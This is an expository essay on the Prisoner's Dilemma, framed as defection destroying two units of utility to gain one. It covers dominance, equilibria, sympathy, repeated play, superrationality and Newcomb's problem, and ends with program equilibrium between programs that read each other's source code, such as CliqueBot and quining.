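# The Prisoner's Dilemma as mutual destruction of utility, and why agents that read each other's source code play it differently

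## What is the game, and why does the classical analysis say to defect?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, yet both end up worse off when both defect than when both cooperate. Credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of Stanford psychologists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the name first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

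In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to testify against the other. Staying silent is cooperation (C) and testifying is defection (D). The story is a way to remember a small table of payoffs, and the argument for defection depends only on those payoffs.

### The payoffs

Many sets of payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs here come from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), where they introduce a study of computer programs that reason about each other. In each cell, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

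| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs are utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces utility as an abstract measure of an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. It need not be money, pleasure, or anything selfish. For most of what follows, only the order of a player's own numbers matters. Their sizes matter when outcomes depend on chance, because a player then compares expected utilities, which are averages weighted by probability.

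Suppose player 1 switches from C to D. If player 2 cooperates, player 1's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and player 2's falls from 2 to 0. If player 2 defects, player 1's payoff rises from 0 to 1 and player 2's falls from 3 to 1. In both cases, player 1 gains one unit and player 2 loses two. The table is symmetric, so the same holds when player 2 switches. As Critch puts it, a player who picks D over C will "destroy 2 units of its opponent's utility to gain 1 unit of its own". We will call this the two-for-one game.

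Adding up each cell gives the cost to the pair. With no defections the two players have 4 units between them, with one defection 3, and with two defections 2. Each defection adds one unit on one side, removes two on the other, and so lowers the total by one. (Adding one player's utility to another's presupposes a common scale, which is a substantial assumption. The argument for defection gets by without it.)

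### Why defection dominates

A strategy is a player's complete choice of how to play. In this game that means C, D, or a lottery between them, such as cooperating with probability one half. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player more utility whatever the other player does.

D strictly dominates C because it yields more whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, D yields 3 and C yields 2. If the other player defects, D yields 1 and C yields 0.

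Defecting is also better when a player is unsure what the other will do. Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. The expected payoff is 2q for C and 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1 for D, so D is ahead by exactly one unit for every value of q. Defection in this game is therefore not a precaution against being cheated, because a player gains as much from it when certain that the other will cooperate as when certain that the other will defect.

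Player 1 can also choose to defect without knowing what player 2 wants, believes or is able to work out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player with a strictly dominant action needs to know only their own payoffs. Textbook game theory usually assumes more: that the players are rational, that each knows the other is rational, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011), which uses the same payoff table, lists this common knowledge among its basic assumptions.

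The dilemma is that two players who each follow the argument end up at (D,D) and get 1 each, when (C,C) would have given them 2 each. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every player and better for at least one. (C,C) Pareto-dominates (D,D) because both players do better. Apt points out that (D,D) is the only one of the four outcomes that is Pareto-dominated by another. Even (D,C), with payoffs 3 and 0, is not Pareto-dominated, because any change that helps the player who gets 0 hurts the player who gets 3.

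The players cannot both do better than (C,C), even by randomizing. If they tossed a coin to decide who exploits whom, each would get 1.5 on average. The payoffs in each cell total at most 4, so no lottery over the cells can give both players more than 2.

### Equilibrium, with and without a mediator

Dominance determines the best choice for each player separately. Game theorists also study which pairs of strategies are stable, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a pair is called a Nash equilibrium.

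The game's only Nash equilibrium is (D,D), where a player who switches to cooperating falls from 1 to 0. At (C,C), either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. At (C,D) and (D,C), the lone cooperator can move from 0 to 1. Randomizing doesn't create another equilibrium. Defecting yields one unit more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a player who cooperates with some probability p above zero would gain p on average by defecting with certainty.

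Nash equilibrium assumes that if the players randomise, they do so independently. Coordinating their choices helps in some games, which raises the question of whether it could rescue cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, two people want to spend an evening together but disagree about where. In Apt's version, they get 2 and 1 if both go to the first place, 1 and 2 if both go to the second, and nothing if they go to different places. If they toss a fair coin to choose a place for both of them, each gets 1.5 on average, and neither can gain by going to the other place instead.

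Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, generalizes Nash equilibrium. *Setting and equilibria* (Farina, 2024) describes it with a trusted mediator who can recommend actions but cannot enforce them. The mediator draws a pair of actions from a probability distribution that both players know, then privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player, after hearing their own recommendation, can gain by taking a different action. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

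It is still not permissive enough to let cooperation in. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, give the condition as a set of inequalities, one for each recommended action and each alternative to it. They write it in costs, and turning it round into payoffs is straightforward. Let π(C,D) be the probability that the mediator draws C for player 1 and D for player 2, and likewise for the other pairs. If player 1 hears "C", obeying must pay at least as much as switching to D:

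2·π(C,C) + 0·π(C,D) ≥ 3·π(C,C) + 1·π(C,D)

Subtracting the left side from both sides leaves

0 ≥ π(C,C) + π(C,D)

Probabilities are never negative, so π(C,C) and π(C,D) must both be zero, which means the mediator can never recommend C to player 1. The same steps for player 2 show that π(D,C) is also zero. All the probability therefore falls on (D,D), where obeying gives a payoff of 1 and disobeying gives 0. So (D,D) is also the only correlated equilibrium.

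The proof used only the fact that D beats C in each column of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (2017) states more generally that in every game with two players and two actions each, a strictly dominated action has probability zero in any correlated equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is because a player who receives the recommendation C does better by playing D, whatever that recommendation reveals about the other player's.

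A looser version of the rules makes the players decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear the recommendation, which gives what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium. This can make a real difference in larger games, and Piliouras and colleagues construct examples in which all the probability sits on strictly dominated actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it changes nothing, because a player who ignores the mediator and always defects gains one unit whenever the recommendation would have been C. A mediator who ever recommends C therefore gives that player a reason to opt out. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves, in a setting with very large populations of players, that whenever one strategy strictly dominates all the others, the only coarse correlated equilibrium recommends that strategy.

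So a mediator who can only give advice can't help players in this position. A mediator who could punish defection or enforce the players' promises could help, but that would change the payoffs or the available actions.

### What the numbers already include

According to Critch, these conclusions hold as long as the payoffs are "truly represented" in the table. His example of a violation is damage to a defector's reputation that is missing from the payoffs. The utilities must also reflect guilt, fear of revenge, pride in keeping one's word and sympathy for the other player, if any of these matter to a player.

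Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars, and both players would feel bad enough about defecting on a cooperator to outweigh two dollars. Then the lone defector's 3 is worth 1 or less. Against a cooperator, C is now worth 2 and D at most 1, so D no longer dominates, and (C,C) is a Nash equilibrium alongside (D,D). If these two people cooperate, their behavior is consistent with the classical analysis, because the game they are playing is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

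Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not defect in every one of their hundred rounds. John Nash, in comments that Flood printed in his report, denied that this was evidence against the theory's account of a single play. In a long series, defecting today can bring retaliation tomorrow, and the payoff table for one round does not include that retaliation.

Most textbooks state the condition correctly, but readers tend to forget it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, blames this on the story about prisoners. In his version, each prisoner faces one year in jail, and testifying takes a year off his own sentence and adds two to his confederate's. This is the same two-for-one exchange, with years in place of utility. If both stay silent, they serve one year each; if both testify, they serve two each; and if only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves three. Subtracting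 each sentence from three gives Critch's table.

The subtraction is valid only if each prisoner cares about nothing but their own years in jail. Yudkowsky complains that human readers cannot really imagine this, because it bothers them to think of a confederate serving three long years on their account. They may therefore prefer (C,C) to being the lone defector, whatever they are instructed to pretend. Readers who conclude that cooperation is the sensible choice have often analyzed a different game.

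His remedy is an opponent for whom hardly anyone feels sympathy. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the only cure is a substance that humanity can produce only by working with a machine from another dimension. The machine cares only about paperclips and wants the substance to make them. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. If both cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gets two paperclips. If only humanity defects, three billion live and the machine gets none. If only the machine defects, it gets three paperclips and nobody is saved. If both defect, one billion live and the machine gets one paperclip. The numbers are again 2, 3, 0 and 1, but this time the reader is likely to want humanity to defect while the machine cooperates, because that saves a billion more people than mutual cooperation and the machine loses only two paperclips.

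The example lets readers check their own intuitions, but it isn't evidence of how people choose. It isn't an argument for defection either. In the discussion under the essay, Yudkowsky remarks that he never said he would defect, and both sides still do better at (C,C) than at (D,D), one by a billion lives and the other by one paperclip. But anyone who thinks that cooperation can be rational in a truly represented Prisoner's Dilemma has to justify it without appealing to kindness or fairness towards the other player.

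One commenter on the essay points out that if both players give equal weight to their own material payoff and the other's, they must assign the same utility to every outcome, so a cell such as (3,0) could never arise. A true Prisoner's Dilemma therefore requires players who still want different things after their utilities account for any sympathy they have for each other.

### The assumption behind the argument

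In the classical analysis, each player controls only their own move. Player 1 picks a row of the table, player 2 picks a column, and changing the row doesn't change the column. A familiar reply to someone who proposes to defect is "Suppose everybody behaved like that?", which Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls as a favourite question of his mother's. In the two-for-one game, the question invites a comparison between (C,C), where each player gets 2, and (D,D), where each gets 1. Both players prefer (C,C), but on the classical analysis neither can choose between these outcomes, because moving from one to the other requires both players to change their moves.

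Every proof above treats the other player's action as fixed, even if that player is a shrewd judge of character who has thought hard about what is coming. The dominance argument compares the two rows within one column at a time. The calculation with q uses the same q for both actions. In a Nash equilibrium, each player considers changing only their own action, and a player who disobeys the mediator assumes the other will still obey.

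The classical argument for defecting assumes that the other player's action stays fixed while one's own varies. That seems reasonable for two people in separate cells who can't see each other's choices, but it is less obviously right for two programs that can read each other's source code before they choose.

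## What does it show to describe defection as destroying two units to gain one?

Critch's phrase about destroying two units to gain one describes a single move, but the whole payoff table, apart from its starting level, follows from it. Let d₁ equal 1 if player 1 defects and 0 if player 1 cooperates, and define d₂ in the same way for player 2. Player 1's payoff is then

2 + d₁ − 2d₂

| Player 1 | Player 2 | 2 + d₁ − 2d₂ | Player 1's payoff |
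|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 2 + 0 − 0 | 2 |
| C | D | 2 + 0 − 2 | 0 |
| D | C | 2 + 1 − 0 | 3 |
| D | D | 2 + 1 − 2 | 1 |

Player 2's payoff is 2 + d₂ − 2d₁, by the same check with the players swapped.

Each player starts with 2 units, and each move changes that total by a fixed amount, whatever the other move is, because no term in the formula contains both d₁ and d₂. Defection is dominant because player 1 controls only d₁, which has a plus sign in front of it. The dilemma arises because the other player's defection subtracts twice as much as one's own adds, so if both defect, each ends up one unit worse off than if both had cooperated.

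### A harm or a withheld gift

The same game has a gentler name, the donation game. Each player can give up c units of utility to give the other b units, where b is larger than c. With b = 2 and c = 1, each player gets 2 − 1 = 1 if both donate and 0 if neither does. If only one donates, the donor gets −1 and the other player gets 2. Adding 1 to every payoff gives the two-for-one game.

Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs doesn't affect any comparison between them, so the two games are strategically identical. Only the baseline differs. Someone who treats (C,C) as normal, with 2 units each, sees a defector as doing damage, while someone who treats (D,D) as normal, with 1 unit each, sees a cooperator as making a gift. Utility scales have no natural zero, so we can't tell from the table which description is right.

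An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes "destroy" sound odd. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the other's color better. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2, and both together at 3, then each gets 2 if they swap and 1 if they both keep their caps. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 3. These are exactly the two-for-one payoffs, but few people would say that Bill destroys two units of Rose's utility by keeping his own cap.

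It can matter a great deal morally whether a defector does harm or merely fails to help. The distinction depends on facts about ownership, promises and expectations that the payoffs leave out. If the players care about the difference, their utilities must already include it, and the two stories may produce different payoff tables.

Does the wording change what people do? An experimenter can present either description as a menu:

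| | Giving | Destroying |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | I get 0, the other gets 2 | I get 2, the other gets 0 |
| **D** | I get 1, the other gets 0 | I get 3, the other loses 2 |

A player's total is what they get from their own choice plus what they get from the other player's. Both menus produce the same four outcomes. The psychologist Dean Pruitt called games presented this way decomposed Prisoner's Dilemmas. In work he published in 1967, people cooperated at different rates under different decompositions of the same table.

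The economist James Andreoni reported a related effect in 1995. His subjects played a public goods game, in which several people each divide money between a private account and a common pot. They cooperated more when the instructions described paying into the pot as helping the others than when they described keeping the money as hurting them. If this carried over to the two-for-one game, describing defection as destruction would make people defect more, the opposite of what one might expect. But the result is weak evidence about two people who meet once, because Andreoni's subjects played in groups over repeated rounds, and later experiments comparing giving with taking haven't all found such a gap.

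### Which Prisoner's Dilemmas fit

Many Prisoner's Dilemmas have no single exchange rate. Whether one does depends on its four payoffs, usually written T (temptation) for a lone defector, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (sucker) for a lone cooperator, with T > R > P > S.

Defecting gains a player T − R against a cooperator and P − S against a defector. One number can describe both gains only if T − R = P − S, or equivalently

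T + S = R + P

The same condition makes the damage constant. A defection lowers a cooperating opponent's payoff by R − S and a defecting opponent's by T − P, and these losses are equal exactly when T + S = R + P. If g is the gain and h is the damage, each player's payoff is R + g·(own defection) − h·(other's defection). Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection only if h is larger than g.

A table in Yudkowsky's essay on the true Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, which pass the test. So do the payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10 that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport uses in his essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*, partly to represent a price war between two firms. The very common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Hofstadter (1985) uses in *Metamagical Themas* for a game among his friends, fail it.

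| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | T + S | R + P | Gain from defecting against C, against D | Damage to a player at C, at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Yudkowsky: 5, 3, 2, 0 | 5 | 5 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Rapoport: 10, 1, −1, −10 | 0 | 0 | 9, 9 | 11, 11 |
| Hofstadter: 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | 2, 1 | 3, 4 |

Yudkowsky's defector destroys three units to gain two. Hofstadter's does the same when the other player cooperates, but destroys four to gain one when the other player defects. If a player in Hofstadter's game thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, defecting gains an expected 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q units, so it becomes more tempting as cooperation seems more likely. In the two-for-one game, defecting gains one unit whatever q is.

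The condition T + S = R + P is easily confused with a weaker one, that every defection lowers the players' combined payoff. Hofstadter's game satisfies only the weaker one: the total falls from 6 to 5 with the first defection and to 2 with the second. This happens whenever the average of T and S lies between P and R. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this property with the philosopher David Gauthier, who gave the Prisoner's Dilemma a central place in his account of morality.

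In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, a single defection from mutual cooperation increases the total payoff. With payoffs of 10, 3, 1 and 0, it raises the total from 6 to 10, and two players who tossed a coin to decide who defects would average 5 each instead of 3. It would be strange to call that defection destructive. Critch's wording fits the game he chose, but it doesn't describe Prisoner's Dilemmas in general.

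### Whose units?

Describing defection as destroying two units to gain one assumes that both players' utilities are on a common scale. The classical argument for defection doesn't need that assumption. If we multiply all of one player's utilities by a positive number and leave the other player's alone, the new numbers represent both players' preferences just as well.

Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten changes the cells to (2, 20), (0, 30), (3, 0) and (1, 10). Player 1's defection now destroys twenty units to gain one, and player 2's destroys two units to gain ten. The players' preferences, the dominant actions and the equilibrium are all unchanged. Only the exchange rate between the players has changed, so that rate is not a fact about their preferences.

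Each player still loses twice as much from the other's defection as they gain from their own. On player 2's new scale, the loss is 20 and the gain is 10. On player 1's scale, they are 2 and 1. This ratio stays the same however we rescale the payoffs, because it only compares payoffs belonging to the same player. The test T + S = R + P survives rescaling for the same reason, as long as we apply it to each player separately.

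Yudkowsky's paperclip story is a good check on which version one is using. If humanity defects, it saves an extra billion people and the machine loses two paperclips. It is hard to see what could make the machine's loss twice as large as humanity's gain. But humanity does lose twice as many lives when the machine defects (two billion) as it gains by defecting itself (one billion). The ratio is the same for the machine, which loses two paperclips when humanity defects and gains one by defecting itself.

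### When cooperation starts to pay

In the two-for-one game, the ratio of gain to damage, g/h, is 1/2. It measures how far the classical assumptions have to change before cooperating becomes the better choice. Because the gain and the damage are constant, the threshold is the same whether we change what the players care about, how long they play or how their choices are connected.

Start with sympathy. Suppose that the numbers in the table are material payoffs, and that player 1 cares about player 2's payoff with weight w, where w = 0 is indifference and w = 1 is equal concern. (The numbers can't be final utilities here, because those already include any sympathy.) Defecting brings player 1 one unit and costs player 2 two, so it changes what player 1 cares about by

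1 − 2w

This is negative when w is above 1/2. Above that weight, player 1 does better by cooperating whatever player 2 does.

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) uses the same two-for-one payoffs and prints the table for w = 1. Both players then value mutual cooperation at 4, a single defection at 3 and mutual defection at 2, so their interests coincide and the dilemma disappears. Howard has in mind relatives who share genes. Biologists know the general inequality, w > g/h, as Hamilton's rule, with genetic relatedness in place of sympathy. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, exactly the threshold in this game.

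With Hofstadter's payoffs, the amount of sympathy a player needs to prefer cooperating depends on what the other player does. The player must give the other's payoff a weight above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. Someone with a weight of 1/2 would therefore defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector.

Repeating the game also gives the same figure. Suppose that after each round the players play again with probability δ, and that each uses a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects and always defecting after that. The strategy is almost as old as the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described it in his comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment, and noted that it is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end.

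A player who cooperates against a grim trigger expects 2 in every round, for a total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 3 immediately and, with both players defecting from then on, 1 in each later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Defecting gains one unit today and loses one unit in every later round, because the players then get 1 each instead of 2. When δ is 1/2, the players expect one more round on average, so the gain and the loss cancel.

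This result is weaker than the one about sympathy. A patient player still prefers to defect against someone who always defects, so permanent defection remains an equilibrium for every δ. The calculation also depends on the players not knowing when the game will end. Howard notes that if both players know the number of rounds, they defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium.

A third route to 1/2 keeps a single round and purely self-regarding players. It drops the assumption that the other player's action has the same probability whichever action one takes. Let *responsiveness*, r, be how much likelier the other player is to defect if you defect than if you cooperate. Defecting brings you one unit for certain, but it also raises the probability of losing two by r. The expected change in your payoff is

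1 − 2r

So cooperating has the higher expected payoff when r is above 1/2. Suppose the other player defects with probability 0.1 if you cooperate and 0.7 if you defect, so responsiveness is r = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Cooperating then gives an expected payoff of 2 − 2(0.1) = 1.8, and defecting gives 3 − 2(0.7) = 1.6.

It is often more natural to think of two players who tend to act alike. Let p be the probability that the other player does what you do, and suppose p is the same whichever action you take. The other player then defects with probability p if you defect and 1 − p if you cooperate, so r = 2p − 1, and the condition r > 1/2 becomes p > 3/4. Computing the payoffs directly gives the same threshold, since cooperating yields 2p, defecting yields 3 − 2p, and the two are equal at p = 3/4.

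An estimate of p should depend on whether a player who cooperated would have reason to expect cooperation, not on how often people's choices match. If two strangers each defect 95 percent of the time and choose independently, their choices match about 90 percent of the time. That is well above 3/4, but their responsiveness is zero, because neither one's choice carries any information about the other's.

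The thresholds for repetition and responsiveness depend on how a player's own gains compare with their own losses, so rescaling the other player's utility doesn't change them. The threshold for sympathy depends on a common scale. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by ten, the weight player 1 must place on them to cooperate falls from 1/2 to 1/20.

### Reasoning alike

Two players who can't communicate might still be responsive to each other because both are rational, according to an argument that Howard traces to a book Rapoport published in 1966. Two perfectly rational players face the same problem with the same information, and each knows this about the other, so they must reach the same conclusion. Then p is 1, the outcomes (C,D) and (D,C) are impossible, and each player should cooperate because (C,C) is better than (D,D).

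Rapoport does not seem to have been deeply attached to the symmetry argument. Howard says that Rapoport didn't press it and later supported a different solution. In his own essay, Rapoport relies on trust instead. He argues that an agreement to cooperate leaves each player with the dilemma of whether to keep it, and that it works if both players are trustworthy and each believes that the other is. That may be good advice, but in the terms used here it changes the players' preferences or adds a commitment to the game, and the symmetry argument is supposed to work without either.

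In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C or D, which would be that friend's move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* paid each player $5, $3, $1 or $0 per pairing. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19. He told them not to consult anyone and to maximize their own winnings.

He reasoned that if logic leads to an answer, it leads everyone to the same answer. He called players *superrational* if they understand this and know that the others understand it too. Such players need only compare the outcome when everyone cooperates with the outcome when everyone defects. Randomizing doesn't help them in the two-for-one game, because if both cooperate with the same probability x, each expects a payoff of 1 + x, which is highest when both cooperate for certain.

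Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors won $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six cooperated for reasons other than superrationality. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector. Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Scott Buresh came closest to reasoning from similarity. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and predicted that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then treated that prediction as fixed and defected.

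The result doesn't refute Hofstadter's argument, which is about what ideal reasoners would do, but it does make the argument hard to apply. A player who accepts every step still has to judge whether the opponent does too, and in the two-for-one game, cooperating makes sense only if the player is more than 75 percent confident that their choices will match. Hofstadter saw that such confidence can be fragile. In a related puzzle, he describes how a player's slight doubt about the others grows once the player realizes that they must all be having the same doubt.

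Some evidence suggests that similarity matters to ordinary players. Ilan Fischer has proposed that people cooperate when their perceived similarity to the opponent exceeds a threshold set by the payoffs. His formula for the threshold, (T − S)/(T − S + R − P), again gives 3/4 for the two-for-one game. In an experiment with 215 undergraduates, he varied both the payoffs and how similar the opponent seemed. Cooperation rose from 33 percent at low similarity to 59 percent at high similarity when the threshold was 0.63, but only from 25 to 34 percent when it was 0.80.

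These figures fit the theory, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that people feel more sympathy for those who resemble them. The same ambiguity affects studies of actual twins, who cooperate more often than strangers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says nobody seems to think the twins in those studies are following the symmetry argument.

### Correlation without influence

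Sidney Nagel, another of Hofstadter's friends, lost sleep over his decision. He wanted to cooperate but could find no way to justify it. He reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, and then defecting was best.

The main objection to the symmetry argument is that two choices can be correlated without either influencing the other. Howard recalls A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who believes that God has already decided who will be saved, and who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. His good behavior may be excellent evidence of his salvation, but it doesn't cause it. Similarly, my cooperating may be good evidence that my double has cooperated in the other cell, but it doesn't affect his choice.

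The disagreement is the same as the one over Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, you can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The closed box is already full or empty, so taking both always yields a thousand more, but people who take only the closed box tend to come away richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each prisoner faces a choice of this kind. The payoffs match those of the two-for-one game if the open box holds 1 unit and each player's cooperation puts 2 units in the other's closed box.

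Under *evidential decision theory*, a player uses the probability that the other defects given each of the player's own actions. Responsiveness is then correlation, so two close replicas should cooperate. Under *causal decision theory*, a player considers what the other would do if the player acted one way or the other. Players in separate cells can't affect each other's choices, so causal responsiveness is zero however alike they are, and defecting is one unit better.

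Hofstadter expected to be accused of believing in magic. He asks the reader to imagine a desk covered with sealed envelopes that contain other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You write down 49, check your work and change it to 39. You now think the other answers were 39 all along, not that they changed when yours did. In the same way, he says, someone who reasons their way to C should conclude that the other rational players have also reached C, even if their answers are already on the table.

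The envelope example answers the charge of magic, but it leaves a gap in the argument for cooperating. People who calculate 39 don't get there by asking which number it would be best for everyone to write. Symmetry implies that two ideal reasoners will give the same answer, but a defender of dominance can accept that and conclude that both will defect, because both will see that defecting is better. A player can get from "we will answer alike" to "so I should answer C" only by treating the common answer as something to be selected for its payoff. Hofstadter himself says that it is misleading to talk of picking an answer. Evidential decision theorists think the step from matching answers to cooperating is sound even if neither player influences the other, while causal decision theorists think it is exactly the mistake the Calvinist makes.

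Howard avoids what he calls the "murky waters of free will, determinism and backwards causation". He replaces the two rational individuals with two computer programs and gives each program the other's code to read. A program can then check whether the other is similar to it, and its action can depend on the other's code through ordinary cause and effect.

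## What changes when the players are programs that read each other's source code?

Howard's two programs are easiest to understand as moves in a larger game, called the *program game*. Suppose Alice and Bob face the two-for-one game, but instead of choosing C or D, each writes a program and submits it without seeing the other's. A computer gives each program the text of the other, runs them, and looks up the two outputs in the payoff table.

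Let A be Alice's program and B be Bob's. Alice plays A(B), the action that A outputs after reading B, and Bob plays B(A). Some programs ignore what they read. CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D, so if Alice and Bob could submit only these two, choosing a program would be the same as choosing an action in the original game.

If a program never outputs a move, the game's payoffs are undefined. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) prevents this by using a small programming language without loops, so every program stops. A player who submits an invalid program gets a very low payoff.

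The two actions are still simultaneous, because each program reads the other's source code and not its output. But Bob's action no longer has to stay fixed while Alice's choice varies. His program takes hers as input, so her choice of program can change what his program outputs, though not which program he submits.

A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither Alice nor Bob could have earned more by submitting a different one, given the other's program. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that this definition avoids the question of how a program should reason about a program that is reasoning about it. Only Alice and Bob have to be rational, and they choose between programs as they would between any other moves.

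### A program that cooperates with its copies

The simplest cooperative program equilibrium uses a program that later authors call CliqueBot:

```
If the other program's text is the same as mine, output C.
Otherwise, output D.
```

If Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs output C, and each player gets 2. If Alice submits any other program, the texts differ and Bob's CliqueBot outputs D. Alice then gets 1 if her program outputs D and 0 if it outputs C, both less than the 2 she gets by submitting CliqueBot. The same holds for Bob, so two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium, and they reach (C,C) in a single play with the payoff table unchanged.

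The table below shows the payoffs if Alice and Bob can choose only from the three programs described so far.

| | Bob: CooperateBot | Bob: DefectBot | Bob: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice: DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice: CliqueBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

When players can choose only among these three programs, CliqueBot does at least as well as either alternative against every opponent, and sometimes better. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with the same structure. Each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, who never cooperates, or do without a lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the other options.

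If Alice and Bob can submit any program, the best choice depends on what the other player submits, unlike in the original game. For every program P, there is an opponent that outputs D when it reads P and C when it reads anything else. P earns at most 1 against that opponent, while a different program that always outputs D earns 3. (If P is DefectBot, a DefectBot with a comment added earns the 3.)

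CliqueBot is at least safe, because it never earns less than 1. It outputs C only when its opponent's text is identical to its own, and such an opponent also outputs C. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call a program *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If Bob submits DefectBot, the best Alice can do is to submit a program that outputs D against it, which earns her 1. DefectBot is such a program, so neither player gains by moving away from a pair of DefectBots. Reading source code adds an equilibrium without removing the old one. (The two are not equally firm. Under Critch's stricter wording, any change of program must lower a player's payoff. Two CliqueBots pass that test. Two DefectBots fail it, because a DefectBot with a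 comment added still earns 1.)

### How a program can contain its own text

CliqueBot compares the other program's text with its own, so it needs a way to refer to its own text. It can't store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would need to contain another copy, and so on forever. A programming language can supply the text, as Tennenholtz's does with the keyword MY PROGRAM, but a program can also get its own text without this help.

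The trick is to store only part of the text and use it twice. Consider this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints that exact instruction. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and call the technique quining.

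CliqueBot can build its own text in the same way, and then compare it with the other program's instead of printing it. The program stores a template, s, which is the text of the whole program with a blank where s itself belongs. It then takes two steps:

1. Fill the blank in s with a quotation of s, and call the result t.
2. If the other program's text is t, output C. Otherwise, output D.

Filling the blank in s with a quotation of s produces exactly the program's text, so t is the program's own text.

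Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that this is always possible. Take any computable rule f that has two texts as inputs. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e such that, for every text y,

e(y) = f(e, y)

So e does whatever the rule f would do given e's own text and y. For CliqueBot, let f(x, y) be C if x and y are the same and D otherwise. The diagonal lemma allows the same kind of self-reference in sentences of arithmetic, and *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses "quining" informally for both.

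### Where the idea came from

Several people proposed the copy test before it had a standard name. The economist Preston McAfee published it in 1984 as a formula in the language of recursion theory. Howard published a version written in BASIC in 1988.

In 1987, Binmore suggested modeling players as Turing machines, which are idealized computers, that exchange Gödel numbers before they play. A Gödel number encodes a text as a single number, so this amounts to swapping source code. According to Barasz and colleagues, who quote the passage, Binmore's analysis rejects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. He also thought that a rational player should be able to exploit opponents who play badly, and not just assume that they reason as the player does. CliqueBot exploits one such opponent, CooperateBot, and earns 3 against it.

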